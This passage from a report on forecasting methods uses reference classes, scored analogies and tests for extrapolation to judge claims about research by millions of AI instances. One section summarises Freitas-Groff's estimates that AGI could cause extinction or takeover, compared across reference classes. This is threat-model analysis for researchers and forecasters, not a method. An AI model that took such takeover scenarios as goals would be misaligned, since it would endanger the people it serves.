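| Japan's Fifth Generation computers | 1982–1992 | Produced parallel computers, but not the intelligent machines its planners hoped for |
| DARPA's machine intelligence programme | 1983–1993 | Ended far short of its goal |
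| Superconducting Super Collider in Texas | Cancelled in 1993 | Congress stopped construction after about $2 billion |

If all six count as failures, the estimated chance of success falls to 5.5 ÷ 12, or 46%. Some entries are debatable. A forecaster could count the war on cancer as a success because of the later treatments, and could leave out the Super Collider because Congress cancelled it largely over its cost. Both changes together raise the estimate to 6.5 ÷ 11, or 59%. None of these percentages is a real success rate, because the eleven programmes are not a random sample. But they show that a forecaster who remembers only the successes will be far too confident.

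The bias can be large even when people remember many cases. Suppose governments had launched 50 crash programmes, 20 of which succeeded, and writers still mention 16 of the successes but only 6 of the 30 failures. The success rate among the remembered programmes would be 73%, although the true rate is 40%. Collecting more examples from the same writers would not correct this, because they remember successes more often than failures. Fox avoided the problem because Kahneman asked him about every team that had reached a certain stage, whether or not it finished.

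An analyst could do the same for crash programmes by listing them using government budgets from when they were launched, before anyone knew how they would end. This would be slow. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) warns that finding suitable projects with valid data is the most time-consuming part of the method, even for ordinary construction.

Restricting the list to programmes of similar size would leave very few cases. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each took at least 0.4% of American GDP at their peak. The Super Collider's entire $2 billion was about 0.03% of one year's GDP, and the DARPA programme was smaller still. Including only programmes above 0.1% of GDP a year would exclude most of the failures in the table, but also the Human Genome Project. That would leave the Manhattan Project, Apollo and perhaps the Soviet Moon programme, whose cost is uncertain.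 Two successes in three cases give an estimate of 63%, with a very wide margin of error.

All these estimates concern whether a programme reached its goal, not how well it used its workers. Engineers on the nuclear aircraft struggled with the weight of the crew's shielding, and long-range missiles took over the aircraft's intended role. More staff would not have solved either problem. The Super Collider's scientists may have been very productive until Congress ended the project's funding. Testing the surge argument properly would require a class with data on how many researchers joined each programme, how quickly they joined, and how the programme's output changed as they did.

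### National research workforces

The only human precedents for research by millions of workers are whole countries or the world. UNESCO counted about 8.9 million full-time-equivalent researchers worldwide in 2018, of whom about 1.9 million worked in China. Two people who each spend half their time on research count as one full-time equivalent.

China had more than two million researchers by 2020, according to OECD figures. Counts from before 2009 are not directly comparable, because China adopted the OECD's narrower definition of a researcher that year and the official total fell by more than a quarter. Under the new definition, the total roughly doubled between 2009 and 2020, growing by a little over 6% a year.

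This class strongly supports a weak version of the possibility claim, that millions of researchers can do useful work at the same time. One country can employ more than two million of them. But they work for thousands of universities, companies and institutes on many different problems, and nobody assigns all their tasks or checks all their results. The precedent fits a developer that spreads its AI instances across many fields or rents them to other organisations. It is much weaker evidence about a developer that directs a million instances towards one goal, such as a better AI model.

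National figures, like past programmes' hiring rates, are a poor guide to how fast AI could expand the research workforce. China could add researchers only as fast as its universities trained them or employers drew them from other jobs, and neither limit applies to AI instances.

China's scientific output also grew as its workforce did, but over the same years spending on laboratories and equipment rose, and Chinese researchers published more often in international journals. A forecaster who used China to support the yield claim, and attributed all the growth in output to the extra researchers, would exaggerate what labour alone achieved.

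### Earlier automation of research tasks

Machines have taken over research tasks before, and those machines resemble AI instances in ways that human workforces do not. A laboratory can buy more of them without training anyone, and can run them all night. The relevant outcome in these cases is how much faster the research went once a machine did one part of it.

DNA sequencing is the most extreme example. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $100 million in 2001 to about $1,000 by the mid-2010s, a factor of 100,000. Biologists sequenced far more genomes and began kinds of research they could not afford before. The development of new treatments did not speed up nearly as much, because researchers still had to work out what the sequences meant and test each treatment on patients.

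Drug companies had a similar experience with robots that test chemical compounds. From the 1990s, the robots could screen hundreds of thousands of compounds against a biological target, far more than chemists could by hand. Yet the number of new drugs approved per dollar of research spending kept falling until about 2010. The decline might have been worse without screening, but screening did not make drug development as a whole much more productive.

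If these cases are a guide, AI instances will multiply the output of the tasks they take over but speed up research as a whole by much less. The cases support the claims about possibility and speed better than the crash programmes do, but they are discouraging about yield. The main objection to this comparison is that sequencers and screening robots each did one fixed task. AI agents already write code, run experiments and monitor them, and a later model might also choose the experiments. If AI instances also take over the slowest remaining steps, earlier automation will be a poor guide.

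### Reference classes in AI forecasting

Forecasters have used reference classes for AI before, mostly to estimate when a powerful system will arrive or how dangerous it will be. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* describes a report in which Tom Davidson asks what someone should expect if they know only how long people have tried to build AGI, how much effort they have put in, and that they have not yet succeeded. Davidson called the answers semi-informative priors, meaning starting estimates that use very little information about AI itself.

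The method extends an old puzzle in which someone who has seen the sun rise on N days, and knows nothing else, can estimate the chance of another sunrise as (N + 1) ÷ (N + 2). For AGI, each year without success counts as a sunrise. AI research began as a field in 1956, so by 2021 there had been 65 such years. Applying the simple formula to each of the next 15 years in turn gives a chance of 1 − 66 ÷ 81, or about 19%, that somebody would succeed in that time.

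That formula also implies a 50% chance of success in the first year, which is far too high for a difficult technology. Davidson's adapted version gives a best guess of an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%, rising to 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. Karnofsky considered AGI more likely than this based on other evidence, and used Davidson's figures to argue that such a view did not need extraordinary proof.

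Davidson also measured effort in researcher-time and computing power instead of calendar years. Even if humanity has in some sense been trying to build AGI for 10,000 years, a large part of the total effort falls in the coming decades, because there are now so many more researchers and computers. If a forecaster extended this method by counting a year's work by one AI instance as another attempt, a million instances would make success look close, but only because the forecaster had assumed that their labour was as valuable as earlier human labour, which is part of what the surge argument has to establish.

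Davidson's estimates depend on how the forecaster counts attempts, but estimates of catastrophe depend even more on the choice of reference class. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff considered several classes that superhuman AI might belong to, including newly intelligent species, threatening inventions, defective products and known threats to humanity such as asteroids. He estimated how often members of each class had caused extinction, or might cause it.

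Freitas-Groff's weighted average was 6.69% for the share of species that died out because a much more intelligent one appeared, but about 0.005% for the chance that a known threat would kill everyone, a difference of more than a thousandfold. Depending on how he combined the classes, his estimate of the chance that AGI would cause human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. He calls the exercise rough and dependent on subjective judgements.

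Past cases can also be used to check how accurate earlier forecasts of AI were. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert in its panel expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one set of problems, about five years earlier than the median expert expected. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Its earlier study of three other tests had found the same tendency in both experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions).

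Flyvbjerg's allowances correct cost estimates by the size of past errors, and a forecaster could correct predictions of AI test scores in the same way. Based on the record so far, the correction would raise those predictions, but the direction of error has changed before. According to Karnofsky, expectations for AI were probably too high between 1956 and 1973. Test scores also measure what one system can do with a set problem, so a forecaster who underestimates them may not be underestimating how well an organisation can use a million copies of that system.

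### Rival classes and how to choose between them

Critics of the outside view complain that it leads to "reference-class tennis", in which each side of a dispute answers the other's class with one of its own. *Multitudinous outside views* gives a hypothetical example. The economist Robin Hanson might compare AI with other supposedly revolutionary technologies that had not yet attracted much investment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, might compare it with the evolution of intelligence, but happening much faster. Each class matches what its advocate already believes about how AI works.

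Freitas-Groff accepts part of this complaint but replies that some classes are more plausible than others. Using a range of classes also shows which comparison a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. For example, people are likely to get a high chance of extinction from his figures only if they take the effect of humans on other animals as their main precedent. Similarly, a 92% chance of success for a research surge requires leaving out every failure.

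One remedy is to fix the rules for choosing cases before looking at the outcomes, which makes it harder to drop an inconvenient case later. For crash programmes, an analyst could write down the countries, years, minimum budget and type of goal, then include every programme that qualifies. The rules should also state what counts as success and how to treat a programme that ended for political reasons. Bias is still possible, because anyone who writes such rules already knows how Apollo ended and could set the minimum budget to include or exclude it. Reporting the result for several minimum budgets would show whether the conclusion depends on that choice.

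*Multitudinous outside views* recommends using several classes at once. A commenter on the post points out that a plain average is often a poor way to combine them, since some classes are less relevant than others and some largely repeat each other. For instance, famous crash programmes also belong to the class of all crash programmes, so averaging the 92% and the 46% would count the Manhattan Project and Apollo twice. The type of average matters too. For the extinction of species, Freitas-Groff's weighted arithmetic mean is 6.69%, but the weighted geometric mean of the same estimates, which gives less influence to extreme high values, is 0.524%.

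The post's author doubts that better weights are the answer and expects forecasters to do best on difficult questions when they combine reference classes with an understanding of causes. One of the post's examples is Tesla's share price. Past prices are a poor reference class, because knowing that the price rose ninefold in a year is little help in predicting where it will go next. If a forecaster treats the price as a random walk, in which each change is independent of the last, the useful data are the sizes of past changes. The choice of reference class therefore depends on the forecaster's theory of how prices move.

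The same approach would lead an analyst of the surge argument away from famous programmes. If the main risk is that AI instances produce work faster than anyone can check it, a better class would contain organisations where submissions grew much faster than the number of qualified reviewers. Scientific journals, patent offices and open-source software projects have all faced this. An analyst could record how quickly submissions rose in each case and how delays and the number of missed errors changed. Finding 20 or 30 such organisations would also be far easier than finding as many programmes the size of Apollo.

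## Scoring several analogies and combining them

A simple reference class counts every case equally, although some cases resemble the target more than others. In a method called structured analogies, experts score each past case for its similarity to the target, and a fixed rule turns the scores into a forecast. Researchers have tested versions of it on strikes, takeovers, government schemes and a space mission, with mostly favourable results, but the tests were small.

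### The five steps

Green and Armstrong (2004) developed the method in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* because they suspected that people find one analogy that supports their forecast and then stop looking. In one of their examples, the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, relying only on a comparison with the British port of Milford Haven. Two researchers objected in 1986 that Milford Haven had not operated long enough to show that it was safe. Ten years later, a supertanker ran aground near Milford Haven and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

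The method has five steps:

1. An administrator writes a short, accurate description of the target, with a list of possible outcomes if that is feasible.
2. The administrator recruits experts who are likely to know of similar situations, preferably at least five.
3. Each expert describes as many analogies as possible, without considering yet how similar they are.
4. The expert lists the similarities and differences, rates each analogy from 0 (no similarity) to 10 (high similarity), and picks the listed outcome closest to what happened in it.
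5. The administrator derives a forecast by a rule chosen in advance. Green and Armstrong used the outcome of whichever analogy the expert had rated highest.

For example, one expert compared a telecommunications company's hostile bid for a rival to a bank takeover (rated 8), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of facilities (3). The bank takeover matched the outcome in which the bid succeeds at about the price offered, so the rule made that outcome the forecast. The expert does not choose the forecast because Green and Armstrong assumed that experts have useful knowledge but cannot reliably process complex information.

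### The test on eight conflicts

Green and Armstrong tested the method on eight real disputes, which they disguised where necessary so that experts would not recognise them. The disputes included nurses threatening further strikes over pay and a country threatening to bomb its neighbour's new dam. Each had three to six possible outcomes, and choosing at random would have been right 28% of the time.

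| Source of the forecast | Number of forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided experts | 106 | 32% |
| Structured analogies, all experts | 97 | 46% |
| Experts with one analogy | 53 | 38% |
| Experts with two or more analogies | 44 | 56% |
| Experts with two or more analogies and direct experience of the closest | 23 | 60% |

The percentages are averages that weight each dispute equally. The method beat unaided judgement in seven of the eight disputes, but the margin varied widely. In the dispute over the dam, accuracy rose from 50% to 92%. In the takeover, only one of the 12 forecasts from structured analogies was correct, which is worse than guessing.

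Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the two methods at random. They also counted 44 forecasts as unaided because the experts had tried to use analogies but could not think of any. These experts were slightly more accurate than the other unaided experts. If they had been unusually poor forecasters, counting them as unaided would have made the analogy method look better than it was.

The 60% figure is less reliable than the 46%. It comes from only 23 forecasts, so chance alone would typically shift it by about ten percentage points. People who can recall several similar disputes and lived through one of them may also forecast such disputes better whatever method they use. General experience does not explain the result, however, since experts with five or more years as conflict specialists did slightly worse than the others.

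The fixed rule seems to have helped. When the experts made their own forecasts after rating their analogies, they were right 42% of the time. In the 22 cases where an expert's forecast contradicted the expert's own analogies, 25% of the forecasts were correct, while the rule would have been correct in 45%.

Combining the analogies did not improve accuracy. Green and Armstrong tried four ways of using all 210 analogies, such as choosing the outcome with the highest total similarity score. These were right 39% or 40% of the time, compared with 46% for the rule that used only each expert's closest analogy. They had chosen that rule before the test, so hindsight did not influence the choice. A long list of analogies may therefore be useful mainly because it is more likely to contain one very close match.

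Consulting others did not improve accuracy either. Experts who worked alone were right 44% of the time, and those who consulted others 42%, although the second group had more experience and took longer. Green and Armstrong's published version of the paper, *Structured analogies for forecasting* (2007), reports the same finding and main accuracy figures.

### Later tests with policies and a space mission

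Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014), in *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, asked 55 experts to forecast the results of two government schemes in a European Union country. One subsidised laptops for students, and the other trained parents in internet safety. Twenty experts used unaided judgement, and another 20 a simplified version of structured analogies in which they made the final forecasts themselves. Ten used the Delphi method, answering two rounds of anonymous questionnaires with feedback between rounds. The last five met over dinner, shared their analogies and agreed on a forecast.

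The average error was 95% for unaided judgement, 87% for the simplified method, 69% for Delphi and 43% for the dinner group. The simplified method did better than unaided judgement only because of one of the five questions, which asked how many weeks it would take half the eligible students to join the laptop scheme. Without that question, its average error would have been 72%, compared with 65% for unaided judgement.

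The dinner group's success conflicts with Green and Armstrong's finding that collaboration doesn't help. The group may have succeeded because its members together recalled three or four analogies per scheme, while experts working alone recalled about one. But there was only one such group, and all five members were highly expert. Nikolopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that their samples were small, and they did not test whether the differences were statistically significant.

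The test most relevant to research surges used a disguised European mission to another planet. In *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami asked business students what share of its scientific objectives the mission would achieve. The students chose from five ranges, from 0–20% to 81–100%, so a random guess would be right 20% of the time. They were right 22.6% of the time unaided, 27.3% with the simplified method, and 57.1% in groups that pooled their analogies.

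The gain from scoring analogies alone is probably not real. The percentages correspond to 12 correct answers from 53 students and then 12 from 44, so the number of correct answers apparently did not rise. The groups' 57.1% corresponds to four correct forecasts out of seven. These groups also met a week after the students first attempted the same question and had laptops and internet access, so they may have done better because they had more time or information.

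According to Litsiou and colleagues, Armstrong and Green calculated in 2018 that structured analogies had reduced errors by an average of 40% across ten comparisons from three studies. This figure is more encouraging, but it comes from the method's developers. The later tests do not replicate the original closely either, because they let participants make the final forecast, whereas Green and Armstrong had used a fixed rule.

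### Investments and films

When many past cases are available, a forecaster can use all of them and give more weight to the most similar ones. In *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012) tested this approach, which they call similarity-based forecasting, on film revenues. They also found that private-equity investors made better decisions when they used a reference class of past investments than when they used a few familiar analogies.

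McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes what appears to be the same experiment. A private-equity group first forecast the return on a current investment by tracing the steps needed for it to succeed, and the median forecast was about 50%. The group then filled in a table of similar investments, with their average returns and how their quality compared. Its original forecast was more than double the return on the most similar investments.

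In the film study, participants looked at a poster and a one- or two-line description, then rated how similar the film was to 40 others with related genres, actors and story lines. The researchers added these ratings to a statistical model that already used information such as the film's budget. In McKinsey's podcast *How to take the ‘outside view’*, Lovallo said the average error was 25%. Lovallo and colleagues found that the new method predicted revenue better than ordinary regression models, which use only information such as budget and genre.

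Lovallo also said that a studio head had put his own average error at 100%, which would mean the method cut the error by three-quarters. That comparison is weak because the studio head was speaking loosely. His example, expecting $100 million and earning $50 million or $150 million, is an error of only 50% of the forecast. The comparison with regression models is better evidence that the similarity ratings helped.

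The studio head said he sometimes used one past film to make a forecast and never more than two. According to *Assessing Box Office Performance* (2014), producers usually compare a new script with five to ten similar films, but it is unclear how to measure the similarity between scripts. Two scripts might share a theme but have very different plots, for instance, so it is not obvious what people should rate.

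The film study seems to conflict with Green and Armstrong's finding that using all the analogies reduced accuracy. The difference may come from the data. Film revenue is a quantity, so errors in opposite directions can partly cancel out, and the researchers had 40 comparison films for each forecast. Green and Armstrong's experts had only a few analogies each and had to choose between distinct outcomes. An analyst of research surges is in much the same position, with few past programmes to use and outcomes that are hard to measure.

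### A scored example with five research programmes

Suppose a developer puts a million AI instances to work on one research goal, and an analyst wants to know whether the developer will reach it. The analyst lists five past programmes, scores how similar each is to the developer's project, and records whether each reached its main goal. The scores below are illustrative.

| Programme | Reason for the score | Similarity | Reached its goal? |
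|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Huge workforce, but mostly builders and operators | 5 | Yes |
| Apollo | Huge workforce, with many engineers | 6 | Yes |
| Human Genome Project | Research goal, with machines doing much of the routine work | 7 | Yes |
| Soviet crewed Moon landing | Large engineering effort in a race with a rival | 4 | No |
| Japan's Fifth Generation computers | Aimed to build more intelligent machines | 8 | No |

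One way to combine the cases is to treat the scores as weights:

estimated chance of success = total score of the successes ÷ total score of all cases

The three successes score 18 of the five programmes' total of 30, so the estimated chance of success is 60%. Green and Armstrong's rule instead uses the outcome of the highest-scoring case. That case is the Fifth Generation project, which did not reach its goal, so the rule predicts failure.

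Suppose another expert points out that the Fifth Generation project employed far fewer people than Apollo, and the analyst lowers its score from 8 to 6 out of 10. The weighted estimate rises only slightly, from 60% to 64%. But the Human Genome Project now has the highest score, so Green and Armstrong's rule predicts success instead of failure.

The weighted estimate is more sensitive to the choice of cases than to their scores. If the analyst keeps the original scores but replaces the Human Genome Project with DARPA's machine intelligence programme, also scored at 7, the estimate falls from 60% to 37%. Without weights, the same replacement lowers the success rate from three in five to two in five. The scores have little effect because they are all between 4 and 8, so no case counts more than twice as much as another.

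Scores within that range could still change the estimate a lot if they all favoured the same side. Giving every success an 8 and every failure a 4 would raise it to 75%, and reversing those scores would lower it to 43%. Someone who wanted a particular answer could therefore reach it using only plausible scores. An analyst can guard against this by having several experts score the cases separately, before they know how the administrator will combine the scores.

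The example does not test the yield claim, and neither do the success rates for crash programmes. Nobody measured yield for most of the five programmes, so scoring that claim the same way would mean guessing the outcomes as well as the scores. Green and Armstrong suggest that administrators could check the facts of well-documented analogies and correct mistakes in the outcomes, but they can do this only if somebody recorded the facts.

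### Differences that a similarity score hides

A single score can hide the difference that decides the outcome. Suppose an expert compares Apollo with AI research on eight features and scores seven of them 9. The eighth, whether somebody can reliably check the work, scores 0. The average is 7.9, so Apollo looks like a close match. But if research fails without reliable checking, Apollo's success is no reason to expect success in AI research.

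An analyst can reduce this problem by tracing causes before scoring anything. If reliable checking is a support factor, for example, the analyst should first ask whether AI developers will have enough of it. If they won't, successful programmes that had it should not count in favour of the surge argument, however high their scores. Multiplying the eight scores instead of averaging them would have a similar effect, since one 0 makes the product 0, but a 0 on an unimportant feature would then rule out a useful case.

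Even with better scoring, the tests provide little evidence about research by millions of AI instances. They concerned outcomes within ordinary experience, such as pay settlements, laptop purchases and film revenues, and experts asked about a strike generally knew how strikes end. Nobody has directed a million AI instances towards one goal, so nobody can compare this with Apollo from direct knowledge of both. A similarity score cannot make up for a difference in scale that nobody has experienced. The administrator may also not have thought to list the real outcome.

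The method is better suited to a smaller question that a developer could answer within months. An administrator might ask how the number of research findings that pass review would change if the developer ran ten times as many agents on one goal, with the same reviewers and the same computing power for experiments. The options could be that the number falls, rises but less than doubles, rises two- to fivefold, or rises more than fivefold. Suitable experts would include people who have managed AI agents, edited journals during a surge in submissions, or run large open-source projects. Many of them would have direct experience of their closest analogy, as the most accurate group in Green and Armstrong's test did. The developer could then run the experiment and check whether the forecasts based on the experts' analogies were more accurate than those of its own staff.

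## Testing whether a projection lies outside the historical range

Nobody has directed five million workers of any kind towards one research goal, so a forecast of what they would achieve has to extend a pattern from much smaller programmes. The political scientists Gary King and Langche Zeng devised two tests that measure how far a forecast goes beyond the data. These tests help an analyst judge whether the forecast depends mainly on past cases or on the formula that extends them.

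### A line and a curve through the same data

King and Zeng's *When Can History Be Our Guide?* (2007) illustrates the problem with a graph of simulated points whose horizontal values all lie between 1 and 2. A straight line and a curve fit the points almost equally well, so the data give no reason to prefer one. Outside that range, the two soon give completely different predictions.

A pair of simple formulas behaves the same way:

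| x | Line: 3x − 2 | Curve: x² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 9 |
| 6 | 16 | 36 |

Between 1 and 2 the formulas never differ by more than 0.25, so the choice between them hardly matters. At 6 the curve's prediction is more than double the line's. Estimating a value inside the range of the data is called interpolation, and estimating one outside it is called extrapolation. The prediction at 6 is strongly model-dependent, meaning that it depends on the chosen formula rather than the data.

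King and Zeng use foreign aid to explain why interpolation is safer than extrapolation. Suppose researchers know how much aid countries receive after one natural disaster in a year and after three, and want to estimate the amount after two. A smooth curve through the known values cannot stray far between them, because if it bends away it has to bend back to reach the next one. At four disasters there is no further known value for the curve to reach, so a single bend can change the estimate greatly.

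Several formulas fit the data, and nobody has observations from outside the historical range to show which is right there, so searching for a better formula does not solve the problem.

### Why confidence intervals miss the problem

Forecasters usually report a confidence interval, a range of values that expresses how uncertain an estimate is. The interval widens as the forecast moves away from the data, but it covers only uncertainty about the values in the forecaster's formula, such as the slope of a line. The calculation assumes that the forecaster chose the right kind of formula.

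*The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* (King and Zeng, 2006) includes a similar graph, in which the curve falls far outside the line's confidence interval. If the curve were the true relationship, that interval, though wide, would miss the correct value. The paper also describes a straight-line model in which one more year of education adds $1,000 to a person's annual income. The same model implies that 50 more years would add $50,000, and nothing in the calculation shows that this is absurd.

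Researchers usually check for model dependence by trying several models and comparing the results. King and Zeng object that they tend to try convenient models, such as the same formula with different control variables, and leave out others that could change the conclusion.

They also proved that the possible disagreement between models grows with distance from the data. Take two models that give about the same prediction at the centre of the data. Suppose that the first formula is never steeper than L₁ and the second never steeper than L₂. Then

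largest possible gap between the predictions = (L₁ + L₂) × distance from the data

If two models' steepest slopes are 3 and 2, their predictions can differ by up to 5 at a distance of 1 from the data, and by up to 50 at a distance of 10. The gap is widest when one model rises as fast as it can while the other falls as fast as it can. These are upper limits, so two models may still agree far from the data, and the proof does not show that reasonable models will disagree there.

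### The convex hull and the Gower distance

Both tests use only the explanatory variables, the features of each case that might affect its result, such as the size of a programme's workforce. They don't need the results themselves, which is useful for research surges because there are estimates of workforce but few measurements of yield.

The first test checks whether the new case lies inside the convex hull of the data, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every past case. With one variable, the hull runs from the lowest value to the highest. For two variables, King and Zeng compare the past cases to nails in a cork board, with a rubber band stretched around them marking the edge of the hull. Predicting a new case is interpolation if the case falls inside the band and extrapolation if it falls outside.

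A case can lie outside the hull even if each of its values lies within the historical range. Suppose every large programme in the data was expensive and every small one was cheap. A large, cheap programme could fall outside the hull, although the data include both large programmes and cheap ones. This is hard to see when there are many variables, and finding the whole hull used to take too much computing power. King and Zeng's algorithm avoids that step by checking one point at a time, which takes seconds.

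The second test measures how far the new case is from each past case. King and Zeng adapted a formula from the statistician John Gower:

G² = (1 ÷ K) × the sum, over all K variables, of |x − y| ÷ r

G² measures the distance between a new case and a past case. It is the average of |x − y|/r across the variables, where x is a variable's value in the new case, y is its value in the past case, and r is its range in the data. For example, if two programmes' workforces differ by 30% of the workforce range and their budgets by 10% of the budget range, G² is 0.2.

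As a rule of thumb, King and Zeng count a past case as nearby if its G² is less than the data's geometric variability, which is roughly the average distance between all pairs of cases. They report what share of the cases is nearby, and suggest giving the rest less weight or leaving them out. They accept that other researchers might set the limit at 1.5 or 2 times the geometric variability.

The distance from a new case to the past cases can reveal a problem that the convex hull test doesn't detect. If the past cases form a ring, a new case in the middle is inside the hull but may have no past cases near it. A new case just outside the hull may still be close to many past cases.

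### What the tests found about democracy

King and Zeng applied both tests to research on the effects of democracy, which political scientists have studied for at least half a century. They used data from the State Failure Task Force, a research group with US government funding. For each country in each year, the data included the form of government and five other features: trade openness, infant mortality, population density, the share of the population in the military, and the effectiveness of the legislature.

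Each new case was a real country in a real year with only its form of government changed. Poland as an autocracy in 1990 and Hungary as a full democracy in 1989 were inside the hull. Canada as an autocracy and Saudi Arabia as a full democracy, both in 1996, were outside it. About a quarter of the data was near the imagined Hungary, but almost none was near the imagined Saudi Arabia.

King and Zeng then made the same kind of change throughout the data.

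| Change in government | Country-years | Inside the hull |
|---|---|---|
| Full democracy to autocracy | 1,775 | 53.6% |
| Autocracy to full democracy | 4,039 | 17.6% |
| Partial democracy to autocracy | 1,376 | 80.5% |
| Autocracy to partial democracy | 4,039 | 61.8% |

The first two rows cover 5,814 country-years, and only 28.4% of these were inside the hull. A researcher who used all of them to estimate the average effect of full democracy on war, trade or any other outcome would therefore rely mostly on extrapolation. King and Zeng think this is roughly true of many published studies with similar variables, although they did not test each study's own data.

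The problem arose even with a large number of cases, because few of them resembled the imagined ones. The smaller changes in the last two rows stayed inside the hull much more often. The result for a country could also change over time. Full democracy in Haiti was inside the hull in the early to mid-1990s, but conditions there worsened, and by 1996 full democracy was well outside it.

### The peacekeeping study

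King and Zeng also reanalysed Michael Doyle and Nicholas Sambanis's 2000 study of 124 civil wars since the Second World War. In the study's model, the odds of successful peacebuilding were 23 times as high with a multidimensional UN operation, one that included civilian work such as economic reconstruction and election oversight. The data contained only seven such operations.

For each war, King and Zeng asked what would have happened if the UN had made the opposite decision about such an operation. All these imagined cases were outside the hull, and on average only 1.3% of the data was nearby. One reason was that the parties had signed a peace treaty in all seven wars with a UN operation, but in only about 20% of the others. The data therefore could not show what such an operation achieves without a treaty.

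To show the consequences, King and Zeng added one term to the model, which let the effect of a UN operation depend on how long the war had lasted. The two models gave almost the same predictions for the actual wars, with six exceptions, but their predictions for the imagined cases were almost unrelated. In the original model, the UN helped most after short wars, while in the modified one it made hardly any difference after short wars and helped mainly after longer ones. An official deciding where to send peacekeepers would reach opposite conclusions depending on which model they used, and the data gave no grounds for choosing between them.

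Doyle and Sambanis stood by their conclusions, citing their knowledge of the cases, visits to the countries and conversations with policymakers, according to King and Zeng's *Detecting Model Dependence in Statistical Inference*. King and Zeng called these excellent reasons but took no position on whether they outweighed the weakness of the statistics. The dispute was partly about whether such knowledge can support a conclusion without adequate statistical evidence.

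### How far away a workforce of five million is

Suppose a developer expects to run 5 million AI research instances. With workforce as the only variable, the hull runs from the Manhattan Project's peak of about 125,000 people to the American space programme's 411,000 in 1965, and the projection is outside it. The distance above the top, in data ranges, is

(5,000,000 − 411,000) ÷ (411,000 − 125,000) = 4,589,000 ÷ 286,000 ≈ 16

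On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal ratios. The space programme was about 3.3 times as large as the Manhattan Project, and the projection is about 12.2 times as large as the space programme. The distance is now

log(12.2) ÷ log(3.3) ≈ 2.1

If the space programme grew by a factor of 3.3 two more times, it would reach about 4.4 million people, a little short of the projection. The projection is outside the hull on both scales, but it looks much closer on the second.

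Two cases are far too few to be a data set, so the calculation only illustrates the method. The result also depends on whom the analyst counts. Counting only the 285,000 people in manned space flight raises the plain distance from 16 ranges to 29, because it brings the two past programmes closer together in size.

The right scale depends on what makes a larger workforce harder to use. If each manager can direct ten people, every tenfold increase in workers adds one layer of management, so the logarithmic scale is suitable. Five million workers would need only about one more layer than 411,000. If each additional worker creates the same amount of checking, the plain scale is better. If any two workers might duplicate each other's work, the difficulty grows with the number of possible pairs, which is roughly proportional to the square of the workforce. On that squared scale, the projection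 lies above the top of the historical range by about 162 times the range's width.

### How the choice of variable changes the verdict

Measuring a different variable can also put the projection inside the historical range. The table below compares 5 million instances with the two programmes on several measures.

| Variable | Manhattan Project | NASA | 5 million instances | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
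| Workforce | 125,000 | 411,000 | 5 million | 16 ranges above |
| Effective labour, 10% of AI work usable | 125,000 | 411,000 | 10.5 million | 35 ranges above |
| Effective labour, 0.2% of AI work usable | 125,000 | 411,000 | 210,000 | Inside |
| Share of American labour force | 0.2% | 0.55% | 2.9% | About 7 ranges above |
| Share of American GDP | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.6% | Inside |

As in the earlier example, the effective labour rows assume that an instance works five times as fast as a person and runs all week. They count each human worker as one unit because no full count of the Manhattan Project's researchers exists. The labour-force row uses an American workforce of about 75 million in 1965 and 170 million today. The last row assumes the developer spends $180 billion a year, an invented figure.

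The GDP result also depends on which estimate is used for Apollo. With Levin and Maas's figure of 0.4% instead of Berg and Ho's 0.8%, the historical range shrinks to a single value, 0.4%, and a developer spending 0.6% of GDP falls outside it.

Someone who wants a favourable verdict could therefore choose the share of GDP, and a sceptic could choose the number of workers. An analyst needs a causal reason for choosing either measure. A programme's share of GDP affects whether anybody will pay for it, because money spent on one goal is not available for others. An analyst could reasonably use that share to judge whether a developer can afford 5 million instances. But the share has little to do with whether the instances would duplicate one another's work, so a projection inside the range of past spending does not support the yield claim.

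The share of the national labour force mattered for past programmes, but AI instances do not leave other jobs empty, so a share of 2.9% would not cause the shortages that the same share of human workers would. For yield, the number of instances is a better measure if the limit comes from coordinating many workers, and their effective labour is a better measure if it comes from checking a large volume of work.

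Adding a variable for whether workers are people or AI instances would put every projection outside the hull, even one with a single AI instance, because all the workers in both past programmes were human. The peacekeeping study had a similar gap, since every UN operation in it followed a treaty. The variable belongs in the test if the kind of worker changes how extra labour affects research. An analyst who includes it needs data from AI developers, because more human-staffed programmes would not help.

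### Whether the tests are too strict

Sambanis and the economist Alexander Michaelides later criticised the tests in *A Comment on Diagnostic Tools for Counterfactual Inference* (2008). They ran simulations in which extrapolation posed no risk of bias, and found that the tests often gave a warning anyway. The tests give more false alarms as the number of cases, n, falls relative to the number of variables, k, which Sambanis and Michaelides call the n/k problem. They conclude that the tests are too severe for many of the data sets political scientists use.

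King and Zeng (2009) respond in *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals* that the critics defined the safe region by assumption. Suppose a researcher has cases with the values 0, 1 and 3, and wants a prediction for 200. If the researcher assumes that the cases come from a distribution over all whole numbers from zero upwards, 200 is a possible value, so by the critics' standard the prediction requires no extrapolation. King and Zeng object that the data still contain nothing close to 200.

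They also reran the critics' simulation and measured how far each case was from its nearest match. The distance grew as they removed cases or added variables, so they regard the extra warnings as correct. Data become sparse quickly as the number of variables increases. With ten variables, each divided into ten groups, putting one case in every combination would take ten billion cases.

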